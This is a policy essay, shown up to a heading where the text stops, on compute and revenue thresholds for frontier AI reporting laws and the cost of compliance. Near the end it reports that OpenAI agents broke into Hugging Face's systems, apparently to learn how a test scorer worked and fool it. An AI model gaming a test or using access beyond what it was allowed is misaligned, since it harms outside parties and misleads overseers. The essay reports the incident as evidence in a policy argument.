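A *token* is a short piece of text, on average about three quarters of an English word. For each token, the computer performs about six operations per parameter, two to multiply and add and about four to work out how to adjust the parameter. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count. DeepSeek's V3, the model from which the company built R1, uses 37 billion parameters per token, and DeepSeek reports that it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or about a third of 10^25. A developer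 chooses the number of parameters used per token and the number of training tokens before training starts.

Compute also tracks cost, since developers pay for chips by the hour. A high threshold therefore excludes companies with little money without requiring officials to inspect their accounts. Compute tracks capability less closely: developers have generally got better models by using more compute, but two models built with the same amount can differ a good deal.

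In comments on a California report, LawAI argued that the right criteria depend on the policy. It said lawmakers should worry more about slowing innovation where many small startups are trying out AI, as in healthcare, than where a few large developers have steady funding, as in frontier development. A compute threshold is meant to separate the small startups from the large developers.

Biden's October 2023 order set a threshold of 10^26 operations, which was aimed at the next generation of models. Outside researchers estimated that training GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, took roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, so the threshold was about five times the compute of the largest model they knew of. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25, which is low enough to cover GPT-4. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal kept 10^26 in a 2025 bill that would make developers submit models for government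 testing. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the high figure is meant to leave out routine commercial AI.

### What the count misses

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the compute a language model needs for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. If it halves every eight months, the requirement falls to a tenth in a little over two years. Around the end of 2028, a developer could then use 10^25 operations to match a model that needs 10^26 today, and a law with a threshold of 10^26 would not cover the new model.

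In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o, which outsiders believe used several times more compute. A developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one, a method called *distillation*. The small model's compute total then leaves out most of the computing that made it good.

A third fault is that a training threshold does not count the operations a model performs while answering. Many recent models write out many intermediate steps before they answer, and they tend to do better on hard problems when they write more steps. A user with a large budget may therefore get more dangerous help from a model below the threshold than another user gets from a model above it.

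In its Advanced AI Framework, the June 2026 proposal on which it based the draft bill, Anthropic (2026) concedes that the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall and that lawmakers may later want a threshold based on capabilities. A capability threshold would bring back the problem that compute was meant to solve, because a developer would have to train and test a model to learn whether the law covers it. Lawmakers could combine the two, using a compute threshold to decide who must test and a capability threshold to decide who owes the heavier duties.

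These faults all let capable models go uncovered. Falling prices instead bring in companies that lawmakers never meant to cover. Lowering the threshold to keep up with better algorithms would cover more small companies, while raising it to spare them would miss more of the efficient models.

### What a training run costs

Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 990 trillion operations per second without the sparsity shortcut. In a large training run, chips are idle much of the time, waiting for data or for other chips, so a developer who gets 40 percent of that speed is doing reasonably well. At that rate, each chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. A run of 10^26 operations then takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $140 million.

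| Training compute | H100 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Time on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 6.9 million | $14 million | 3 days |
| 10^26 | 69 million | $140 million | 29 days |
| 10^27 | 690 million | $1.4 billion | 9½ months |

DeepSeek's figures for V3 allow a rough check. The company reported 2.79 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, and assumed a price of $2 an hour, for a total of $5.6 million. Its chips managed about 3.3 × 10^14 useful operations per second. At that speed and price, 10^26 operations would cost about $170 million. The hourly price matters as much as the speed. At $3 an hour, the $140 million in the table becomes $210 million.

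Producing a model costs a company much more than the computing for its final training run. DeepSeek said the training cost it reported left out earlier research and experiments. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent only a minority of its 2024 research and development computing budget on the final training of models it released. In an earlier study of models such as GPT-4, Epoch AI estimated that staff made up 29 to 49 percent of development costs. A company that trains one model using 10^26 operations probably needs several hundred million dollars.

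The cost of a fixed number of operations falls as chips improve. It has roughly halved every two years over the long run for the chips that AI researchers use, though scarcity can temporarily raise rental prices. If that pace holds, the training run that costs $140 million in 2026 will cost $70 million in 2028, $35 million in 2030 and about $14 million in 2033, which is what a run of 10^25 operations costs now. Developers can make the cost fall faster by using lower-precision numbers, because newer chips perform more such operations per second and the thresholds count all operations equally, whatever their precision.

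Some of Appenzeller's startups spent $100 million on training in their first year. At $2 an hour, that buys 50 million chip-hours, or 7 × 10^25 operations if a startup puts everything into one run. Of the two thresholds in dispute, such a company could cross 10^25 and still have most of its money left for experiments and failed runs, but it could not reach 10^26.

### How many models and companies are above the thresholds

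Nobody outside the government or the companies can give an exact count, because most leading developers have stopped publishing the numbers of parameters and tokens. Outsiders estimate the compute from what they know about a company's chips and how long it used them.

By the middle of 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 FLOPs. Most came from large developers such as OpenAI and Google, but the list also included a model from Mistral, a French company founded in 2023. Far fewer models had passed 10^26 FLOPs. Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first that Epoch AI placed above that level. Both counts must be much higher now. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* puts the leading models of late 2026 at around 10^27 FLOPs.

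In 2025, AI governance researchers Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations of training compute by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26. They expected each year to add more models than the one before. They also considered a moving threshold, which would cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. They forecast that this threshold would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year.

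Counts of models overstate the number of companies, since one company may release several large models a year. The Commerce Department's 2024 estimate of at most 15 companies also included owners of large clusters. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the FRONTIER Act, counts roughly five companies in that bill's top tier, though that tier requires billions of dollars as well as a large model. It seems reasonable to guess that a threshold of 10^26 alone would cover ten to twenty companies worldwide at the end of 2026, and a threshold of 10^25 must cover more.

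How many of these developers are startups depends on the definition. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all grew on investors' money, and Anthropic and xAI are less than six years old. If any young, privately funded company is a startup, then startups train a large share of the world's largest models. But hardly anyone in this debate means these companies when they talk about sparing startups.

Younger laboratories with a great deal of money and few customers are harder cases. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion in its first funding round in 2025. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by then without selling anything. Either could pay for a run of 10^26 operations. A startup can also reach 10^25 operations soon after its founding. Inflection AI, founded in 2022, announced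 in November 2023 that it had trained its Inflection-2 model with about 10^25 operations on 5,000 H100s.

### Adding money to the test, and moving the line

A threshold based on compute alone can cover a small company, so lawmakers have begun to add a financial condition. In July 2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) added a revenue threshold of $100 million a year to the definition of a large developer in the bill that became SB 53, "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". According to the committee's later analysis, the figure had risen to $500 million by September.

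A revenue condition alone would miss a laboratory that trained frontier models with plenty of capital but no revenue. *Congress moves at tech pace* makes this criticism of an earlier federal draft. Safe Superintelligence would have fitted that description. The FRONTIER Act therefore counts spending on AI development as well. Its text, reproduced in *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, includes spending on fine-tuning, security and evaluation, whether or not the company's accounts treat it as an investment, so a company cannot use that accounting choice to keep the cost of a training run out of the count.

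The texts also differ on who can change the threshold:

| Law or proposal | Compute threshold | Financial condition | Who can change the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order (2023) | 10^26 | None | The Secretary of Commerce |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (2025) | 10^26 | None | Congress, if the Secretary of Energy proposes it |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | $500 million in revenue, for the heavier duties | The state legislature |
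| FRONTIER Act (2026) | 10^26 | None for the lightest duties | An under secretary, who may raise it |
| Anthropic's framework (2026) | 10^25 | $500 million in AI revenue, or $1 billion a year on AI research and development | An agency reviews the criteria every year |

Appenzeller's "time bomb" fairly describes a threshold that only a legislature can change, but it fits the FRONTIER Act less well. According to Rep. Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), an under secretary could raise the compute, revenue and spending figures by rule so that the Act reaches only developers whose work presents catastrophic risk. But the under secretary would not have to use this power, and the startups that would gain most from an increase would have little time to lobby for one.

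### Anthropic's framework and draft bill

Anthropic's framework covers a developer only if it develops models that require more than 10^25 operations to train, and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test can cover developers that a revenue test alone would miss because they earn too little from AI.

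A covered developer would owe much more than the notices and answers that Biden's order required. It would have to:

- publish a safety framework, follow it, and certify each year that it has done so;
- publish a report on its models' risks every six months, and a document on each new model that is materially more capable or has weaker safeguards;
- report critical safety incidents to the government within 15 days;
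- engage an independent evaluator, who would publish a review of its risk report;
- protect its model weights against theft and test those defences;
- give employees a safe way to raise concerns.

The framework also sets out several ways to let the government block a dangerous model. One suggested safeguard would require an agency to sue rather than act alone. When Anthropic published the framework, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that it was time "to go beyond transparency" (Quartz, 2026).

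Politico reported on 16 October 2026 that Anthropic had been showing congressional offices a draft bill. The draft would require developers to test their models, publish safety frameworks, issue transparency reports for new models, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents to the Commerce Department, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) and Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Evaluators registered with Commerce would periodically review each developer and its models. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a Reuters report. An evaluator who found a listed imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell Commerce.

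To suspend a model, Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., and no other agency could suspend one. The judge could act only on a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. That risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

Much of the criticism was that the draft was too weak. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected to the high bar for halting a model and to the omission of harms such as fraud. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Sacks, by contrast, thought the draft would reach too far.

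### Sacks's objection and Anthropic's answer

Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, had already told Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman in a post on 13 September that their companies had "a duopoly on frontier intelligence", measured by market share, revenue growth and model capability. He objected to evaluators policing competitors "who aren't even at the frontier". Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces the post.

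When the draft became public, Sacks attacked its threshold, posting that as written it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St. He repeated the criticism on 30 November, after Amodei published a second essay asking for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes, he argued that 10^25 is about a hundredth of the compute of the leading models, so the rules would reach developers of less capable systems. Smaller firms and independent developers would then bear costs that richer laboratories could absorb more easily.

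Sacks is right that 10^25 operations is now well behind the frontier. That threshold was half of GPT-4's estimated compute in 2023 and is about one percent of a leading model's in late 2026. But a lower threshold still has a purpose, because whether models need supervision depends on how dangerous they are, not on how far they trail the leaders. At the pace of improvement Epoch AI found, a model trained with 10^25 operations in late 2026 should roughly match one trained with 10^26 in late 2024. Epoch AI knew of no model trained with that much compute until Grok 3 in February 2025, so models at 10^25 may now be about as capable as the best models of that time. Sacks's argument will also weaken with time, because at the same pace models at 10^25 would match today's leaders in about four and a half years.

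Anthropic's fullest reply to critics of the draft came from Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team and is quoted at length in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. Cimino described the draft as a translation of the framework into legislative language and said it did not include everything Anthropic wanted. His list of four main criticisms omits the compute threshold and covers state laws, the standard for blocking a model, the level of harm required, and whether the company had learned enough from the summer's incidents.

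Anthropic has answered the general charge for longer. In October 2025 its co-founder Jack Clark wrote that simple rules with thresholds that protect startups could benefit the whole industry, as The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports. Amodei has said the company tries to exempt smaller companies that are unlikely to produce frontier models. He cites SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both of which use a revenue figure of $500 million, though Lawfare notes that startups dispute his account. (Whether Anthropic wants such rules in order to hold back its rivals is a separate question.)

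### Whom the financial conditions exempt

The draft probably contains the framework's two financial tests, which would exempt most of the companies Sacks describes. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the bill represents the framework's proposals, but Baker Botts describes the tests as part of the framework without saying that they are in the draft. Mowshowitz regards the draft as a modified version of the FRONTIER Act, which requires transparency and incident reports from any developer above the compute threshold, whatever its revenue. If Anthropic kept that structure and lowered the threshold to 10^25, a startup that crossed it would have to file those reports even if it had no customers, and Sacks's complaint would be largely correct.

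If the law also includes tests for AI revenue and research spending, Appenzeller's startup, with $100 million for training and little revenue, could train a model well above 10^25 operations and have no reporting duties. Inflection AI would probably have been exempt in 2023 too, unless it spent most of the $1.3 billion it raised that year within twelve months. The law would apply to an independent developer only if it spent $14 million on the training run and also had either $500 million in AI revenue or a $1 billion research budget.

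Young laboratories with billions in funding would be covered once they spent the money fast enough. A company that spends $1 billion a year on research and puts a fifth of it into one training run can pay for about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. For a laboratory without revenue, the spending test therefore works much like a compute threshold of 10^26. The startups Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence could meet it.

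A compute threshold is harder to apply to companies that build on other developers' models. ChinaTechNews' *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports that in July 2026, during an argument about Chinese open-weight models, Sacks praised Thinking Machines and the coding company Cursor for training Kimi K2.5, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, further on their own data. By Moonshot's published figures, Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion parameters per token and was trained on about 30 trillion tokens, which took roughly 6 × 10^24 operations. If a law adds the original developer's compute to the startup's own, the startup would pass 10^25 with another 4 × 10^24 operations, which would cost less than $6 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Reaching 10^26 would cost about $130 million.

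The revenue test would not have exempted Cursor, which said in late 2025 that it had passed $1 billion in annualised revenue. Whether the law covered Cursor would depend on how much training it did and whose operations counted. The framework refers only to developers who "develop AI models requiring more than" 10^25 operations. That could mean the developer's own operations alone, or also those another company used to train the underlying model.

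Sacks's word "eventually" matters because training costs are falling. On the price trend above, a training run of 10^25 operations would cost about $1.4 million by 2033. Almost any software company could then afford one, so the compute threshold would no longer exclude any company with $500 million in AI revenue. By then, many established software companies may earn that much from products with AI in them, especially if the law defines "AI-derived revenue" loosely. They would be a small minority of Silicon Valley companies, and few would be startups, but many would never have trained a model near the frontier.

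The annual review in Anthropic's framework could prevent this if the agency had the power to raise the threshold and used it. A threshold tied to the largest training run, like the one Kumar and Manning tested, would rise automatically, but it would release a model from the rules once rivals trained larger ones, even if the model was as dangerous as before. Raising the figure to 10^26 now would be simpler. It would match the other federal proposals and exempt Appenzeller's startups regardless of what the draft says about revenue. However, it would also exempt companies that meet the financial tests but train efficiently enough to stay below 10^26.

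## What reporting costs a company

For a company that a reporting law covers, the cost of compliance is whatever it spends because of the law and would not have spent otherwise. The costs fall into six parts:

- **Writing the reports.** Few companies would send a quarterly notice to the Commerce Department unprompted. Most leading developers already publish a document with each new model, so a transparency report costs them only the extra content.
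- **Running the tests.** This can be the most expensive part. Large developers mostly do it anyway, for their customers and their own safety policies. A startup might not test whether its model helps with biological weapons unless a law made it.
- **Legal review.** Nearly all of this comes from the law.
- **Paying auditors.** Some developers already let outsiders test their models, but few would pay someone to check whether they follow their own safety framework.
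- **Delay.** This arises only if the company must finish something before it can train or release a model.
- **Penalties.** The company risks a fine, and spends money on checking its reports to avoid one.

The same reporting duty can cost a startup more than a large laboratory, even if both file identical reports, because the laboratory had already paid for the tests. Alex Bores, the New York assemblymember who wrote the state's RAISE Act, argued that most AI companies would have to change little and that the law would remove the incentive to cut corners. If he is right, the law would be most expensive for companies that would otherwise have done the least testing, which supporters of reporting would call its purpose.

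### The Commerce Department's 5,000 hours

The official estimate most relevant to the federal dispute is the Commerce Department's, which put the reporting work at 5,000 hours a year for all companies combined. Commerce expected at most 15 companies to report. If 15 shared the work equally, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or about two months of one person's time.

The two figures imply an average of at least 333 hours per company, not "a maximum of 333 hours" as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) read them. If only five companies had to report, the average would be 1,000 hours.

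Commerce did not explain how it reached its estimate of 5,000 hours or convert it into dollars. It could have asked the companies that answered its January 2024 survey how long their responses took. The estimate also covers owners of computing clusters. According to the Federal Register, the compute threshold for models was above "all or virtually all models in use", so some of the 15 companies may have had only a cluster to report.

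Industry groups thought the figure too low. CCIA's *Comments to BIS on Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models* (2024), from a trade association of computer and internet companies, said that 333 hours "vastly underestimates" the work. The Chamber said its members agreed, and listed who would have to contribute, including the people who run the computing infrastructure, build the models, test them and forecast customers' demand for computing, plus the lawyers for each group. Neither gave its own estimate. The Chamber's list describes a large company, which would need time to coordinate five departments that a startup with seven employees doesn't have.

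The trade groups mainly asked for less frequent reports. The Chamber wanted them once a year. CCIA wanted them once or twice a year, and asked for 60 days to answer questions instead of the 30 Commerce had proposed. SIIA (2024), a software industry association, also called the quarterly schedule a significant operational burden. CCIA asked that companies with nothing new to report be allowed to confirm that. Commerce had said its system would let them do so, but the text of the rule was less clear.

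In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, asked three chatbots to play a compliance officer, a job none of them has done, and estimate the hours the Commerce rule would take in its first year. ChatGPT's estimate was 280 hours, Grok's was 380 and Claude's was 1,140. From these and similar answers about California's privacy rules, Rinehart concluded that official estimates are probably too low. For the Commerce rule, that conclusion depends almost entirely on Claude's estimate, since ChatGPT's was below the official average and Grok's was only 14 percent above it.

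Rinehart also cites an outsider's guess that the cost is $570,000 to $815,500 a year, from Peko Wan, chief executive of the cryptocurrency payments company Pundi X. At $300 an hour, that is about 1,900 to 2,700 hours.

A 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, is better evidence that official estimates can be badly wrong. Rinehart reports that the office examined 200 estimates of paperwork burdens and found that one agency had underestimated a burden by as much as $270 million, while another had overestimated one by more than 12 million hours.

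### State laws and European estimates

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, but no developer seems to have published what it has spent to comply, and there seems to be no official estimate of developers' costs under SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 covers the state's own expenses, such as the Labor Commissioner's work on whistleblower complaints. Developers have published the documents the law requires. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) announced one two weeks before the law took effect. A finished document gives little idea of how many people worked on it or how much of it the company would have written anyway.

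The only estimates of the hours needed to comply with the RAISE Act come from chatbots. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, reports 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 in each later year. These estimates are for a more demanding bill than the one New York enacted. It required regular outside audits and required companies to keep test records for five years.

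The table prices these estimates at $300 an hour, roughly the pay and overheads of a very well-paid AI researcher, and compares them with the $14 million cost of a 10^25-operation training run.

| Estimate | Hours in the first year | Cost at $300 an hour | Share of a $14 million run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce rule, 15 companies | 333 | $100,000 | 0.7% |
| Commerce rule, 5 companies | 1,000 | $300,000 | 2.1% |
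| Commerce rule, chatbots | 280 to 1,140 | $84,000 to $342,000 | 0.6% to 2.4% |
| Early RAISE bill, chatbots | 1,070 to 2,810 | $321,000 to $843,000 | 2.3% to 6.0% |

The cost also depends on the hourly rate, which may be higher for small companies. In its official estimate for new privacy rules, California assumed that a risk assessment would take a business 120 hours at an average wage of $56.40 an hour, or $6,768 in total. Rinehart points out that many small businesses would have to hire consultants, and that the same work costs $17,760 at $148 an hour. This supports Andreessen Horowitz's point about startups without lawyers, although both sums are tiny compared with the cost of a training run.

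The most detailed estimate for large models comes from *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), published by The Future Society, a non-profit that favours stricter rules. It covers the cost of complying with an early draft of the EU's AI Act, which demanded more of developers than a reporting duty would. The paper assumes that each model needs three operations or legal staff and two specialist testers for three months, in addition to the developer's existing testers. It puts each specialist tester's salary at about €425,000 a year, the highest the group found advertised. The estimate also includes an outside evaluation, technical documents and a quality management system.

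| Training compute | Internal tests | Outside evaluation | Documents and quality system | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €363,000 | €101,000 | €360,000 | €0.82 million |
| 10^25 | €483,000 | €138,000 | €360,000 | €0.98 million |
| 10^26 | €644,000 | €410,000 | €360,000 | €1.41 million |

In this table, the compliance cost rises by about 70 percent while compute rises a hundredfold, so the cost is largely fixed, as startups' defenders say. But this result comes mostly from The Future Society's assumptions that internal testing takes a third longer for each tenfold increase in compute and that the documents cost the same for every model.

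The group called the costs negligible, at 0.07 percent of the investment in a model trained with 10^26 operations and 0.42 percent at 10^25. But it assumed that the developer buys its chips, which brings the investment at 10^26 to almost €2 billion. A startup that rents its chips pays much less for the run. Measured against this smaller expense, the same compliance costs come to about 1.1 percent of a $140 million run and 7.6 percent of a $14 million one, at the exchange rate of late 2023.

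The most alarming European figures also don't measure what a frontier developer spends on reporting. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites an estimate that complying with the EU's AI Act could account for up to 17 percent of the total cost of an AI system. A team led by Moritz Laurer made that estimate in 2021 for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, by comparing about €29,000 of compliance work with a system that cost €170,000 to build. Germany's Federal Statistical Office estimated that compliance for a high-risk system costs about $600,000 at the start and $100,000 a year after that, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*.

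In its essay on evidence, Andreessen Horowitz makes a sensible proposal for getting better data on compliance costs. Every state disclosure law would give companies a voluntary way to report these costs, and the Commerce Department would run an anonymous web portal for the same purpose. The firm could start by asking the startups it funds what they spend on compliance.

### How costs vary with company size under other rules

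In financial reporting, economists have measured compliance costs much better. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals, requires public companies to assess their internal financial controls. Section 404 also requires the larger ones to pay an auditor to check the assessment.

In 2006 the Government Accountability Office compared companies that had already complied with section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Those with a market value of $75 million or less paid their auditors a median of $1.14 per $100 of revenue, compared with $0.13 for those worth more than $1 billion. Large companies paid more in total, but the cost rose much more slowly than revenue.

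This comparison includes the ordinary audit that every public company needs. In a 2010 paper, the finance economist Peter Iliev isolated the effect of section 404 by comparing companies just above an exemption threshold with similar ones just below it. Companies whose publicly traded shares were worth less than $75 million could postpone compliance. Section 404 roughly doubled audit fees for companies above the threshold, and on balance it lowered the market value of small companies that had to comply.

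The history of section 404 also gives some support to the trade groups that distrusted Commerce's figure. In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission expected companies to spend an average of $91,000 a year, excluding auditors' fees. Two years later, a survey of 217 companies by Financial Executives International, an association of finance officers, found an average first-year cost of $4.36 million. The survey included auditors' fees and covered companies with average revenue of $5 billion, so the two numbers are not directly comparable, but the official estimate was still far too low. If Commerce's figure was too low by a factor of ten, each of 15 companies would need 3,333 hours, at a cost of about $1 million.

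Other evidence suggests that compliance costs are proportionally highest at mid-sized workplaces rather than the smallest. Francesco Trebbi, Miao Ben Zhang and Michael Simkovic used data on the jobs people do at American workplaces to estimate that complying with regulation took an average of 1.34 percent of the wage bill from 2002 to 2014. The share was highest at workplaces with around 500 employees and lower at smaller and larger ones. One likely reason is that many rules exempt small employers, so the burden is heaviest for companies that have just outgrown the exemptions but are still too small to spread the cost.

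Critics of AI regulation often cite the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2018 privacy law. Chinchih Chen, Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente compared companies in 61 countries by how much their industries sold to the EU. They estimated that the law cut exposed companies' profits by about 8 percent and their sales by 2 percent, and that smaller companies bore most of the loss. But the GDPR applies to companies of almost every size and restricts what they may do with personal data, which for some is their whole business. A rule that makes a few developers file reports covers only those developers and doesn't restrict how they use personal data.

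Sarbanes-Oxley is the better guide because it has a size exemption. It suggests that compliance costs have a large fixed part, that an exemption spares companies below the limit, and that lawmakers should worry about companies near it. Feng Gao, Joanna Wu and Jerold Zimmerman found in 2009 that some companies under the $75 million limit seemed to stay small on purpose, investing less and paying more cash to shareholders. An AI company is unlikely to turn away customers to keep its revenue under $500 million, but it could much more easily stop a training run at 9 × 10^25 operations to stay below a threshold of 10^26.

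### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer spends $1.5 million a year on compliance staff. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2024) assumed a cost of $270,000 a year for one employee at a federal standards agency. At that rate, $1.5 million would pay for five or six people, but at an AI company it would pay for perhaps three or four. The $1.5 million is also close to The Future Society's total for a model trained with 10^26 operations.

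This staff costs about 1 percent of a $140 million training run (10^26 operations) and about 11 percent of a $14 million one (10^25 operations). A lawmaker who wants to keep the cost below a chosen share of a training run can divide the compliance cost by that share to find the smallest run the rule should cover:

| Compliance cost per year | Threshold if it may take 1% of a run | Threshold if it may take 10% |
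|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $10 million (7 × 10^24) | $1 million (7 × 10^23) |
| $1.5 million | $150 million (1.1 × 10^26) | $15 million (1.1 × 10^25) |
| $15 million | $1.5 billion (1.1 × 10^27) | $150 million (1.1 × 10^26) |

If a rule relies on compute alone, a threshold of 10^26 operations is about right for duties that need a small staff. A threshold of 10^25 is too low unless the duties are light. For example, a notice that costs $100,000 a year could reasonably apply at 10^25, because it would equal less than 1 percent of the training run's cost.

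As chips get cheaper, the cost of the same staff rises relative to the cost of a training run. On the price trend described earlier, it would be about 4 percent of the cost of a run of 10^26 operations in 2030 and 11 percent in 2033. Lawmakers would have to double the compute threshold every two years to keep the share at 1 percent. They could instead set the threshold in dollars. SB 1047, a California bill the governor vetoed in 2024, set it at $100 million in training costs, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). But a dollar threshold would no longer cover dangerous models once they became cheap to train.

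A financial condition protects small companies more reliably than a compute threshold alone. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists a revenue line of $500 million for both state laws, and a $1.5 million staff would cost 0.3 percent of that. Nobody has measured the true cost, but even if it were ten times higher, it would be 3 percent. Under a threshold of 10^25 operations with no financial condition, that higher cost could exceed the cost of the training run.

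The 11 percent figure also applies to an unusual company that spends $14 million on a single run and nothing on other training. One of the startups Guido Appenzeller described, with $100 million for training in its first year, would spend 1.5 percent of that amount on the staff. That cost would be an even smaller share of its whole budget, which would also include salaries and research.

### Delay, penalties and investors

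Delay could cost a startup far more than compliance staff. A company that spends $100 million a year spends more than $8 million a month, so a month spent only waiting would cost over five times as much as the staff. In practice, the loss would be smaller because its engineers would work on something else. The Future Society's estimate allows three to five months for internal tests but counts only the testers' salaries, not the cost of delay.

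Only some duties could delay a release. Companies would have filed Commerce's quarterly reports during training, without holding up a release. A mandatory pre-release audit could delay a release for as long as the auditor takes, or longer if qualified auditors are scarce. For a startup racing competitors, a delay may do more harm than the expense of complying.

The cost of penalties is harder to estimate, because a company that reports honestly may never pay one. Under the Commerce proposal, a company that failed to report risked a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison for those responsible, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2024). SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own safety framework, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. This uncertainty costs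 money even if no one is fined, since lawyers will review every promise before the company publishes it. SB 1047 would have capped the penalty for a first violation at 10 percent of the cost of computing, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. That would have been up to $1.4 million on a $14 million training run and up to $14 million on a $140 million one.

A leak of reported information could also hurt a company. NetChoice told the Washington Examiner that the audits and data sharing in the FRONTIER Act could put entrepreneurs' trade secrets at risk. In 2024 CCIA complained more specifically that Commerce wanted companies to email sensitive information. The government could fix that cheaply by providing a secure way to file.

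The remaining cost is investors' caution. In a 2018 working paper, Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States before and after the GDPR took effect. Relative to the United States, weekly deals in the EU fell by about 18 percent and the average amount raised per deal by about 40 percent. The study covered only the first months under the law, when some investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would apply it. The GDPR also affected nearly every startup with customers, whereas a reporting duty for 15 companies should frighten far fewer investors, unless they expect Congress to lower the threshold before the startup they are funding has grown.

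## The argument for keeping reporting duties

Even a cheap report wastes money if nobody learns anything from it. People who want to keep reporting duties, or bring back the federal one, therefore need to show that developers have information the government needs and would not otherwise get. Their argument has five premises, which come from different people:

1. Developers know things about the risks of their models that the government and the public do not. Noam Kolt, Markus Anderljung and colleagues start from this point in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024).
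2. Some of this information matters before a model's release, or concerns models that only the company itself uses. Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argue this in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025).
3. Voluntary disclosure tends to be partial or late, and a company can stop it when it likes. In the Los Angeles Times, Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission who now helps run the institute AI Now, called self-regulation a consistent failure.
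4. A company that can pay for a very large training run can pay for a report. The Commerce Department relied on this in 2024 when it gave small companies no exemption from its proposed rule.
5. The government can act on what it learns. Commerce wanted the reports partly to judge which models the armed forces could rely on and what an enemy could do with them.

### What outsiders cannot see

When Hugging Face found an intruder in its systems in July 2026, it could work out from its own servers what the intruder had done, but not who had sent it. OpenAI had the rest of the evidence, including transcripts in which its agents reasoned about what to do next. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, later studied about 1,300 of these transcripts. They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how a test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, according to *OpenAI, independent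 firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face could hardly have learned the agents' motive from its server logs.

Kai Chen, OpenAI's head of alignment research, acknowledged in September that outsiders need more evidence, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. The company published six reports of model misbehaviour that month but warned that they do not show how often it occurs. Working that out would require access to a company's full logs.

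The main objection is that companies will let their lawyers write the reports. The penalties for false disclosures that Matt Perault points to make this more likely, since a company that risks a fine for each wrong sentence will write as few sentences as possible. Even OpenAI's 37-page account of the intrusion, which no law required, omits the prompt its researchers gave the agents and contains no code. Forlini found Hugging Face's account shorter but more technical.

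Narrow questions would make vague answers easy to spot. An official could ask when the company first noticed a problem, which systems the model entered and whether the test is still running. A lawyer has much more room to be vague when the question is how likely a catastrophe is. But officials would often like to know that likelihood, and they can't learn it from a list of dates and systems.

### Models that stay inside the company

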